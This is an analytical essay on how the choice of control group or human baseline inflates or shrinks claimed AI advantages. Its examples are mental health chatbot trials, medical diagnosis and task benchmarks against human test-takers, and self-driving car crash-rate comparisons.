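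The treatment also included human supervision. Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted participants if something had gone wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore compared a supervised chatbot with a waitlist, and an unsupervised one might do worse.

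A waitlist was a reasonable control for a first trial by the standard of Mohr and colleagues, who accept weak controls early in a treatment's development. It also let every participant eventually try Therabot. Heinz and colleagues knew the researchers might give the two groups different amounts of attention, so they planned equal contact where they could. They also called for future trials with an active control and with in-person therapy of the same length. The overstatement came mostly from how people described the result afterwards.

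### A workbook as the control

Limbic Care is another therapy app that uses a language model. Its developers recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They gave 322 the app and the other 218 a PDF workbook like those therapists hand out as homework. Both contained the same exercises and explanations from cognitive behavioural therapy, so any difference in results would reflect what the app's chatbot and other features added.

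Over six weeks, people used the app for an average of 61 minutes and the workbook for 16 minutes, but symptoms improved no faster with the app. The table compares the fall in depression scores with the result of the Therabot trial, which used the same questionnaire.

| Chatbot and control | Time | Fall with chatbot | Fall in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, waitlist | 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
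| Therabot, waitlist | 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
| Limbic Care, workbook | 6 weeks | 2.97 | 2.81 | 0.16 |

The 0.16-point advantage corresponds to an effect size of about 0.04. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of −0.6 to 0.9 points, far below Therabot's advantage.

The table does not support crediting the stronger control with removing the other three points or so. People with the workbook improved about as much as Therabot's waitlist group had after four weeks, and less than that group had after eight. The treated groups differed more, with Therabot users improving at least twice as much as Limbic Care users. Therabot users may have been more depressed to begin with, because Limbic Care's developers also admitted people whose only problem was anxiety. They also spent about six hours with their chatbot, compared with one hour for Limbic Care users.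 Either difference could explain Therabot's larger advantage, regardless of what the control group received.

Limbic Care's developers concluded that its effect on symptoms was comparable to that of standard care. This result is good news only if the workbook given to the control group helped people, and on average they opened it about four times and looked at it for a quarter of an hour. Both groups may have benefited from the exercises, or both may have recovered at the rate they would have anyway. Separating these possibilities takes a third group that gets nothing. A trial with only an active control therefore can't show whether the treatment is better than no treatment, which a waitlist comparison can show fairly well.

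The developers reported better results for "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a particular problem and recommends exercises. About 30% of app users completed at least one, and anxiety fell faster in people who completed more of them. But users chose whether to do the sessions, and those who did may have been more motivated or already recovering. The developers then compared these users with people who had read a reasonable amount of the workbook. They found a significant difference in how well people coped with work and social life, but not in anxiety, depression or sleep. That difference is hard to interpret, because random assignment doesn't make the most motivated members of each group comparable.

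Twelve people in the workbook group also used Limbic Care, which anyone could download, and the developers left them out of the analysis. Chatbot use will be harder to detect in future trials, since people in any control group can discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot. As more of them do, even trials with a waitlist control will be comparing one chatbot with another.

### A book club as the control

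*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a trial of Rosie, a chatbot that pregnant women and new parents can ask about their own and their baby's health. Researchers led by Elizabeth Norell randomised 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups to Rosie or to a children's book club. Book club members received a monthly book and could contact the study staff. Rosie's users earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45, and nearly all of them asked at least one.

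After 12 months, depression scores were 0.23 points lower with Rosie than with the book club (95% interval 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). Anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). The groups also did not differ significantly in emergency visits, postnatal check-ups, contraception or sleep. Among participants who joined while pregnant, Rosie users reported 40% more pregnancy complications. The researchers treated this as a lead for further study, since it could reflect chance or greater awareness of symptoms.

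Norell and colleagues suggested that the books and the contact with staff may have narrowed the difference between the groups. That is possible, but the participants also had little room to improve on depression. Their median score at the start was 3 out of 27, so at least half of them could not have improved by the 3.5 points that separated the groups in the Therabot trial. Rosie was also designed for much more than therapy. The trial might well have found no difference even with a waitlist as the control.

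The trial does not rule out a small benefit either. By a rough calculation, the interval for depression extends to an advantage of about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the average effect in reviews of chatbot trials.

*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of a Spanish version with 30 participants, again with a book club as the control. Over three months, anxiety fell significantly in the chatbot group (p = 0.02), but the difference between the groups was far from significant (p = 0.65). A pilot this small was unlikely to detect a real difference, so it does not show that the chatbot failed. But the significant result is a before-and-after change, like the 51% for Therabot, and it would have been the only result if the pilot had had no control group. Norell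 and colleagues still wrote of the chatbot's "preliminary promise" for reducing anxiety and stress.

### Group therapy as the control

A trial from April 2026 points the other way. It compared a conversational AI platform with face-to-face group therapy for university students with psychological distress. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), students who used the AI had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than those in group therapy.

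Few chatbot trials have used a control that sounds as demanding as group therapy, and the result shows that a chatbot's advantage can persist when it is compared with real treatment. Freedland and colleagues' idea of formidability implies that how demanding the control was depends on how much the students in group therapy improved. A chatbot is also available at any hour, while a group meets at set times. The students who used the chatbot may have benefited from easier access, so the comparison cannot show that the AI was better at therapy than the people who led the groups. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the investigators, who think such systems are probably best used alongside other care or as an early intervention.

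### Average effects across chatbot trials

These four chatbots differ in so many ways that we can learn little about the control groups by comparing their trials. Meta-analyses can compare more trials at once. The largest recent one, *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026), covers 39 randomised trials. In the 38 that measured depression, with 7,401 participants, chatbots had an average effect on depression of 0.31 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46). The average effect on anxiety was 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51). Most of the chatbots were of an older kind that selects from prewritten replies, and only eight trials tested generative ones.

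*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials, including Therabot's, of chatbots that generate at least some of their replies. The average effect on depression, anxiety and similar problems was 0.30, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would lie in a new trial of the same general kind, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, a range that includes both large benefit and considerable harm.

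A third review appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results from 20 trials of generative AI. The effect on depression was 0.21 in favour of the AI (0.02 to 0.41), and the effect on anxiety, 0.14, was not significant. The reviewers repeated the depression analysis with a stricter method, which widens the interval because it is hard to estimate how much trials vary when there are few of them. The interval then included zero (−0.04 to 0.46), so whether the effect on depression is statistically significant depends on which of two standard methods is used. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias.

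All three averages are well below the effects in the Therabot trial, but each combines comparisons with waitlists, reading material and other activities. Adding more waitlist trials could therefore raise an average even if no chatbot improved.

### Comparing trials by type of control

To test whether the type of control mattered, Sohn and colleagues compared trials whose controls were on a waitlist or only filled in questionnaires, trials whose controls received information or some form of attention, and trials whose controls received another active treatment. The effects did not differ significantly between the three groups for either depression or anxiety. This is the best evidence against the idea that weak controls inflate chatbot results, and it comes from more trials than the other reviews had.

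How much weight the result deserves depends on how small a gap the test could have detected. Suppose half of the 38 depression trials had used a waitlist and half a stronger control, and the true gap between them was 0.3, about what Cuijpers and colleagues found in psychotherapy. Effects of roughly 0.46 against waitlists and 0.16 against stronger controls would produce the overall average of 0.31, so the apparent benefit would be almost three times as large in the waitlist trials. Yet a rough calculation suggests that, with results this scattered, a comparison would reach significance only a little more than half the time. Splitting the trials into three groups lowers the chance further. The test would probably have detected a gap of 0.5.

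Sohn and colleagues estimated an effect two to three times as large in longer trials as in shorter ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but they warn against concluding that short and long treatments work equally well. Likewise, a non-significant difference between trials with different types of control group does not show that the choice of control makes no difference.

The scatter in the results is a second difficulty. I², the share of the variation between trial results that exceeds what chance would produce, was 85% for depression and 94% for anxiety. The trials must therefore differ in ways that strongly affect their results, and one of these is who took part. Chatbots had an effect of 0.64 in people with a diagnosed condition or serious symptoms, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms. (Some of the "clinical" samples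 had a physical illness, such as diabetes or arthritis.) The first and last figures differ by 0.57, nearly twice the gap one might expect from the control group.

Differences between participants could easily hide an effect of the control. If researchers tended to use waitlists in studies of healthy students and active controls in studies of patients, the students would have less room to improve, which could cancel out the boost from using a waitlist. If they tended to do the opposite, the waitlist trials would show larger effects than the waitlist alone could produce. This analysis considered one characteristic at a time, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Cuijpers and colleagues could adjust for several characteristics at once because they had 333 trials.

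Zhang and colleagues included the type of control group in a model with two other characteristics. Trials with active and passive controls differed by 0.07 (p = 0.77), but the p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.55, so the result doesn't rule out a gap of 0.3 in either direction. Their "active" category also included routine care along with self-help books and education about mental health. Munder and colleagues found that routine care in psychotherapy trials often amounts to very little, so some of these "active" controls may have provided little care.

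The type of chatbot made a larger difference in the same model. Chatbots that mainly offered company and emotional support had an effect of 0.77, while those that guided users through tasks had almost none (0.007). This result is also uncertain because it is based on 14 trials, but it suggests that differences between chatbots are another reason the control group's influence is hard to see.

The chatbot evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no gap between waitlists and stronger controls to a gap as large as in psychotherapy. Failing to find a gap in 38 scattered trials is weak evidence against one. The main reason to expect a gap is the much larger body of psychotherapy trials. Chatbot trials recruit similar people, use the same questionnaires and also promise waitlist groups treatment later, so it would be surprising if the choice of control affected results only in psychotherapy.

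### Separating the chatbot from the experience of using an app

A person who downloads a mental health app may feel better because the app has good content, but also because they have done something about the problem, expect the app to work, and check in with it every day. Researchers call this second kind of benefit a digital placebo effect. They would need to compare a sham app with no app to measure the effect, and compare a chatbot with the sham app to remove it from the chatbot's result.

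Neither the workbook nor the book club controls well for participants' expectations. In the Limbic Care trial, both groups said at the start that they would prefer an app to a workbook, so people who received the PDF had reason to feel short-changed. That should have favoured the app, so it is more telling that the app did not reduce symptoms more than the workbook did. The children's book club gave Rosie's control group regular contact but no reason to expect their mood to improve.

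An older chatbot would be a closer match because it also offers conversation, constant availability and the appearance of a treatment, and lacks only the ability to compose its own replies. In the November 2026 review, generative systems engaged users more and showed more empathy than rule-based ones, but users did not form a stronger bond with them than with other conversational programs. Yesil reports that the reviewers could not tell whether the benefit came from the generative model itself or from the standard therapeutic advice it delivered. Zhang and colleagues excluded every trial in which the control group also used a chatbot, so their average of 0.30 estimates the benefit of having a chatbot over having none and cannot show whether generative AI improves on older chatbots. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds, but that test also had little power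 because there were so few generative trials.

Trials that compare a chatbot with a convincing sham would have to be large. If the chatbot's advantage were 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 105 per group in the Therabot trial.

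## Human test-takers as the baseline for AI ability

When a company reports that its model outscores doctors or programmers, the human baseline is the measured performance of people who took the same test as the model. These people do the same task as the model, whereas nobody in the control group of a chatbot trial does the chatbot's job. The human baseline does not estimate what would have happened without the AI system, but weaker test-takers still produce a larger baseline gap, as a weaker control group does.

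Whoever designs the comparison chooses the human test-takers, their pay, the time and tools they get, and how to summarise their scores. These choices affect only the human score, while the choice of questions also affects the model's score.

### Expertise and information

Neuromyelitis optica is a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the optic nerve and spinal cord. *Multimodal AI diagnostic system for neuromyelitis optica based on ultrawide-field fundus photography* describes an AI system that looks for signs of the disease in wide-angle photographs of the retina. The researchers compared the system with six ophthalmologists on 200 images. The doctors judged the images first without clinical information about the patients, then with it.

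| Test-takers | Images alone | With clinical information |
|---|---|---|
| Residents (under 3 years' experience) | 33.3% | 70.2% |
| Attending physicians (3 to 10 years) | 56.8% | 85.7% |
| Specialists (over 10 years) | 78.3% | 98.0% |
| AI system | 90.2% | 97.8% |

On the images alone, the system led the residents by 57 percentage points and the specialists by 12. In the second test, which added clinical information, it led the residents by 28 points and did not lead the specialists. The added information raised the residents' score by 37 points and the specialists' by 20, while the system's second score was only 8 points above its first. "Outperforms ophthalmologists" would be a fair summary of some of these comparisons, but it would be false for the comparison with specialists in the second test. The system looked better when the test-takers were inexperienced and when they lacked information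 that a doctor would normally have.

These percentages are rough. The study compared the system with only six doctors at three levels of experience, so each of the doctors' figures comes from very few people. The researchers also call the system's results "precision" and the doctors' "accuracy", which may not be quite the same measure.

Residents can be a reasonable baseline. In a clinic with no specialist, a junior doctor may be the only alternative to the system, and the researchers have such places in mind. The problem arises when people make claims about "doctors" without specifying which ones. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025), a commentary by three clinicians, cites an analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI diagnosed 52% of cases correctly, about as good as non-expert doctors and significantly worse than experts. The models in those studies are now old,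 but even at the time, whether AI matched doctors depended on which doctors it was compared with.

### Doctors without colleagues or textbooks

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the 20% rate of experienced physicians.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 detailed accounts of hard-to-diagnose patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The test-taker, human or AI, reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file answers, and makes up plausible results for tests that the real doctors never ran. Once the test-taker commits to a diagnosis, another model grades it from one to five, and a score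 of four or more counts as correct.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the most likely one, and a third objects to expensive tests. In the most accurate setting, several panels work on the case separately and another panel picks the final answer.

The human baseline was 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same chat interface as the AI systems and completed 36 cases each on average. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information.

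| Baseline | Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO's lead at 85.5% | MAI-DxO's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average physician, unaided | 19.9% | 65.6 points | 4.3 |
| Best physician, unaided | 41% | 44.5 points | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's o3 model by itself | 78.6% | 6.9 points | 1.1 |

MAI-DxO ran on o3, so the last row shows that the underlying model accounts for most of its lead over the doctors. In the first two rows, replacing the average doctor with the best one changes "four times" to "twice". The average is suitable for claims about a typical generalist working alone, while a claim to beat any doctor would have to be tested against the best. But the top score among 21 people is partly luck, especially when each has seen only a few dozen cases, so 41% probably overstates how well that physician would do on a new set.

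Carvalho and colleagues criticise the comparison for using too few physicians and unusual cases, and for testing the physicians without their normal resources.

The number of physicians matters least. A small sample makes an average less certain but doesn't bias it, and these 21 people produced 764 diagnoses. Even counting each of the 56 cases they saw as a single observation, the 95% interval around their average is only about 10% to 30%. More generalists like them would probably have scored about the same. Specialists might have scored differently, since generalists normally refer patients with suspected unusual cancers to them.

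The unusual cases are a more serious problem. The journal picks them because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients turned out to be healthy or to have something harmless. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false alarms. A family doctor whose patients mostly have ordinary illnesses is right to suspect those first, but this test penalizes that habit and does not penalize an AI system for suspecting rare diseases too readily.

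Nori and colleagues explain that the physicians were not allowed to search the web because they could have found the original case reports, which are online, and because some search engines display AI-written summaries. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) add that the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or generative AI "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance".

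The risk that doctors will find the answers online is a good reason to block web searches, but not to ban textbooks printed before the cases appeared. A language model can draw on the great deal of medical writing it was trained on without looking anything up. A closed-book test lets it keep that advantage while denying doctors the references they normally use. Testing raw performance this way is reasonable for finding out how much each can do from memory, but a patient would want to know how the system compares with a doctor who can check a reference book or call a colleague.

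Microsoft's researchers also had little reason to expect individual doctors to do well. King and Nori write that no single physician can cover the full range of these cases, and Nori and colleagues ask whether hospital teams would be a better comparison. Individual doctors were not what Freedland and colleagues, writing about clinical trials, call a formidable comparator.

The study did not include a stronger baseline, so nobody knows how far one would have reduced the lead. MAI-DxO might well have won anyway, because doctors with books and colleagues would have had to more than quadruple their score to catch up, which seems unlikely. But if a team of specialists had scored 60% (an invented figure), the lead would have been 25 points instead of 66.

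The headline figures for AI cover all 304 cases, whereas the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. This mismatch does not inflate the AI systems' advantage, because they tended to do better on those 56. Ordering more tests doesn't fully explain MAI-DxO's higher accuracy either. Its most accurate setting cost $7,184 per case, compared with the physicians' $2,963, but a cheaper setting got 79.9% of cases right for $2,396. The effect of time is harder to judge. The physicians had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent 11.8 minutes on each, and some might have done better with a reason to work more slowly.

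### Human working time as a unit of difficulty

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually takes much less time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, the shortest of which take a person a few seconds and the longest many hours. They paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the longer ones. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary mean. AI models then attempted each task about eight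 times. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The steepness β and the horizon h come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the curve gives it an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

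OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so slower test-takers make AI look better. If every person had taken twice as long, every model's horizon would double, even though no model had solved any more tasks.

Kwa and colleagues used a handful of real problems from METR's own code to test how much the choice of people matters. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. At those rates, o3's 110 minutes of contractor time would be 6 to 22 minutes of maintainer time. The difference is probably smaller for METR's main tasks, because their designers tried to make them solvable without background knowledge. Still,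 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its human times are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their usual jobs. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Contractors are a sensible baseline for predicting what a model can do, since the model is also new to the code. In the experiment with METR's own code, the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. But an employer who takes an "eight-hour horizon" to mean a day's work by one of their experienced staff is assuming a stronger baseline than the one METR measured.

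Pay also affected the results. METR gave its contractors bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged contractors to guess quickly, or to give up and move on to a task with a better chance of a bonus. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. When the researchers scored the contractors the same way as the models, the human time horizon was about an hour and a half, even though contractors could spend up to eight paid hours on a task. By that measure, o3 was already ahead of the contractors whose times had set the scale. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, and the pay scheme supports their view.

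In most comparisons, people who give up make the AI look better. METR's method has the opposite bias because it discards failed attempts. The people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to quit, so the remaining times are too short, which makes the models' time horizons too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, estimated that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

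Another error inflates the horizons of the best models. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so some of the longest tasks in the collection are probably shorter tasks that happened to get slow test-takers. A rough correction lowers those models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler also calculated that if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

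The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the rate of growth unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%. An error that differs between short and long tasks could distort the trend, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to its more capable contractors. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

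Even a reliable trend in AI time horizons may not represent steady progress in ability. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

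Seven of METR's tasks, from a set called RE-Bench, reverse the roles of time and score. They are open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training program run faster, and people had eight hours to do as well as they could. A model succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Had METR stopped everyone after two hours, the bar would presumably have been lower, and models would have cleared it more often. With a week, it would have been higher. A claim that a model "matches human experts" on such a task is incomplete without the time limit. (The RE-Bench test-takers could also use AI tools, so this is partly a baseline of people working with AI, and a harder one to beat.)

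### Questions that favour people or models

The medical journal's cases were meant to be hard for people. Designers of other tests instead look for questions that current models get wrong. Kwa and colleagues point out that this biases the comparison with humans by making models look weak.

*Humanity's First Exam* is a clear example because its designers at Google documented every step. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted simple questions that would be embarrassing for a leading model to miss, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variations with different names or layouts and applied a similar rule to those.

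Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that people could answer. Four people attempted each of 315 original questions, with pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI, and got 80.3% right. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved. According to the published counts, this left 251 questions, on which the human score was 90.8%. A further check for ambiguous questions reduced the set to 136 original questions, but the human score was still 90.8%, so the first cut accounts for the whole rise.

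The human score is probably somewhat higher than a new group would get on the same exam. Kelly and colleagues used the same four people's answers to choose the questions and to calculate the score, so questions on which those people happened to be lucky were more likely to be kept.

Despite both kinds of selection, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, including the variations, which were about as hard as the originals. One likely reason is that models have improved since the questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models available between May and July 2026 got wrong, and 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after they had finished choosing. This kind of selection lowers scores most for the models used in it. Because of the selection, a model that gets 3% of the questions on this exam wrong should also have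 an error rate below 3% on simple questions in general.

Kelly and colleagues emphasise a stricter result. They grouped each original question with three variations and asked how often a model would get all four right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. This measure is useful to anyone who needs a model to work every time, but it has no human baseline. Each person answered a question once, and nobody attempted the variations. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would get all four versions right 68% of the time and all 16 answers right 21% of the time. Real people are more consistent, because someone who can count the mugs once can usually do it again, but nobody has shown that they would beat the models on this measure.

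Whether a model outperforms humans also depends on how the human answers are combined. One person working alone scored 90.8%, below the leading models. But the selection rule guaranteed that at least three of the four people solved each question in the final exam, so a majority vote among them would have scored 100%. Because the rule guarantees that score, it is not evidence that groups are infallible. Comparing a model with individuals makes it look better than comparing it with a group, just as comparing MAI-DxO with single doctors did.

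The mix of subjects also affects the size of the models' lead over people. Among the original candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest subjects for people and the hardest for models. More than half of the final exam tests vision or spatial reasoning. The models' lead would grow if the exam gave more weight to logic, and might disappear if every question used pictures.

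Models, like people, do better with more time. Kelly and colleagues ran most of the models they tested at the highest available reasoning setting, which lets a model work on a problem longer before answering. On the strict measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% at its high setting and 8.0% with almost no reasoning. The human participants worked at their own pace and typically took about a minute per question. A human baseline collected under a tight deadline would be a poor match for a model score reported at the highest setting, because that setting gives the model as much time as it can use.

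### Missing details about test-takers

Readers can work out these effects only when researchers describe their test-takers, and many do not. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models, using a checklist that covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though companies and researchers often call models "super-human".

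*HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how well people answer questions about images, audited 101 reports on tests of visual ability in AI models. Of these, 49 included a human baseline and 47 gave a numerical score for it. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Both details matter when the task is to read small print or count overlapping objects. Without them, a reader cannot tell how long people had to answer or whether they could see the image properly.

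*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes minimum reporting standards for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. It asks developers to state how many people they tested for the human baseline, what qualifications those people had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources people could use and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and provide another reference point, such as expert judgement.

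Microsoft's paper on MAI-DxO discloses most of this, including the ban on outside resources. The disclosure allowed Carvalho and colleagues to identify the problem within months, but it did not make the baseline stronger, and the "four times higher" claim still reached people who would never read the limitations section.

Good baselines also require more labour as models take on longer tasks. Testing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled labour. Kwa and colleagues already relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks without a usable human time, and METR estimates that these are less accurate than a single timed attempt. In May 2026, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. According to the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,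 2026), measuring these abilities is also becoming more difficult.

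## Human accident rates as the baseline for self-driving cars

Nobody sends self-driving cars and human drivers round the same course and compares their scores. A claim that a car drives more safely than people compares two crash rates from ordinary traffic:

reduction = 1 − (machine's crashes ÷ machine's miles) ÷ (humans' crashes ÷ humans' miles)

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars' rate is therefore 82% lower (1 − 0.67/3.77). The figures cover the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

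Waymo has nearly exact counts of its own crashes and miles, because its cars have sensors and federal rules require it to report collisions. The figures for human drivers are estimates based on crashes in police reports and miles in government traffic data, both of which leave out a good deal.

### Unreported crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Companies running self-driving cars, by contrast, had to report any physical contact until the rules changed in June 2025. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

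Figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), show what happens if one ignores this mismatch. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. On those figures, Waymo's cars would seem to have crashed 83% more often than human drivers.

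Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 64 of the 372 met this test, which reduced Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. The test is subjective, but Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, got a similar result by having a language model apply a written version of it to similar data from all companies. The model classified 27% of incidents as certainly or possibly reportable, compared with 22% for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's rate were raised by the same proportion, it would still be about 61% below the human rate.

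Waymo makes the opposite correction. It leaves its own injury crash count unchanged and scales up the human count to include crashes not reported to the police. If 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without it, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74%.

| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
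|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60 to 75) |
| | Injury crash | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68 to 89) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are rough calculations from its published percentages and counts. The interval for injuries is narrow, from 79% to 85%, so the correction for unreported crashes matters more than chance. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily quantify the uncertainty in that correction, and that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit its cities. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage in those two categories.

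The result for injuries has been stable. Jang cites a Waymo study at 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, and a later one at 56.7 million miles in which the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable one.

### Roads, cities and time of day

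Freeways have few crashes per mile because they have no cross traffic, turns across oncoming traffic or pedestrians. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so its human baseline excludes freeway crashes and miles. Including them would lower the human crash rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

Crash rates also vary between cities and between streets within a city. Waymo therefore uses crash data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas without that weighting. For Phoenix, their human benchmark was 1.33 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 1.95. The correction for unreported crashes would by itself produce that ratio of 1.47. For San Francisco, the human benchmarks are 1.27 and 6.71. Most of that fivefold gap probably comes from geography, since Waymo's cars spend much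 of their time on dense city streets while the wider urban area includes quiet suburbs, though the two comparisons also cover different years.

Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than the lower baseline and 90% fewer than the higher one. Waymo's baseline is closer to the counterfactual of someone else driving on the same streets. The company chose the weighting itself, but it publishes the data other researchers need to check it.

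Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes of all kinds was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference, and the human figures support that explanation. About 53% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, probably because many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded, not because drivers there are much better at avoiding them. The missing crashes lower the human rate and shrink Waymo's apparent advantage. Arizona also requires a report for $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000.

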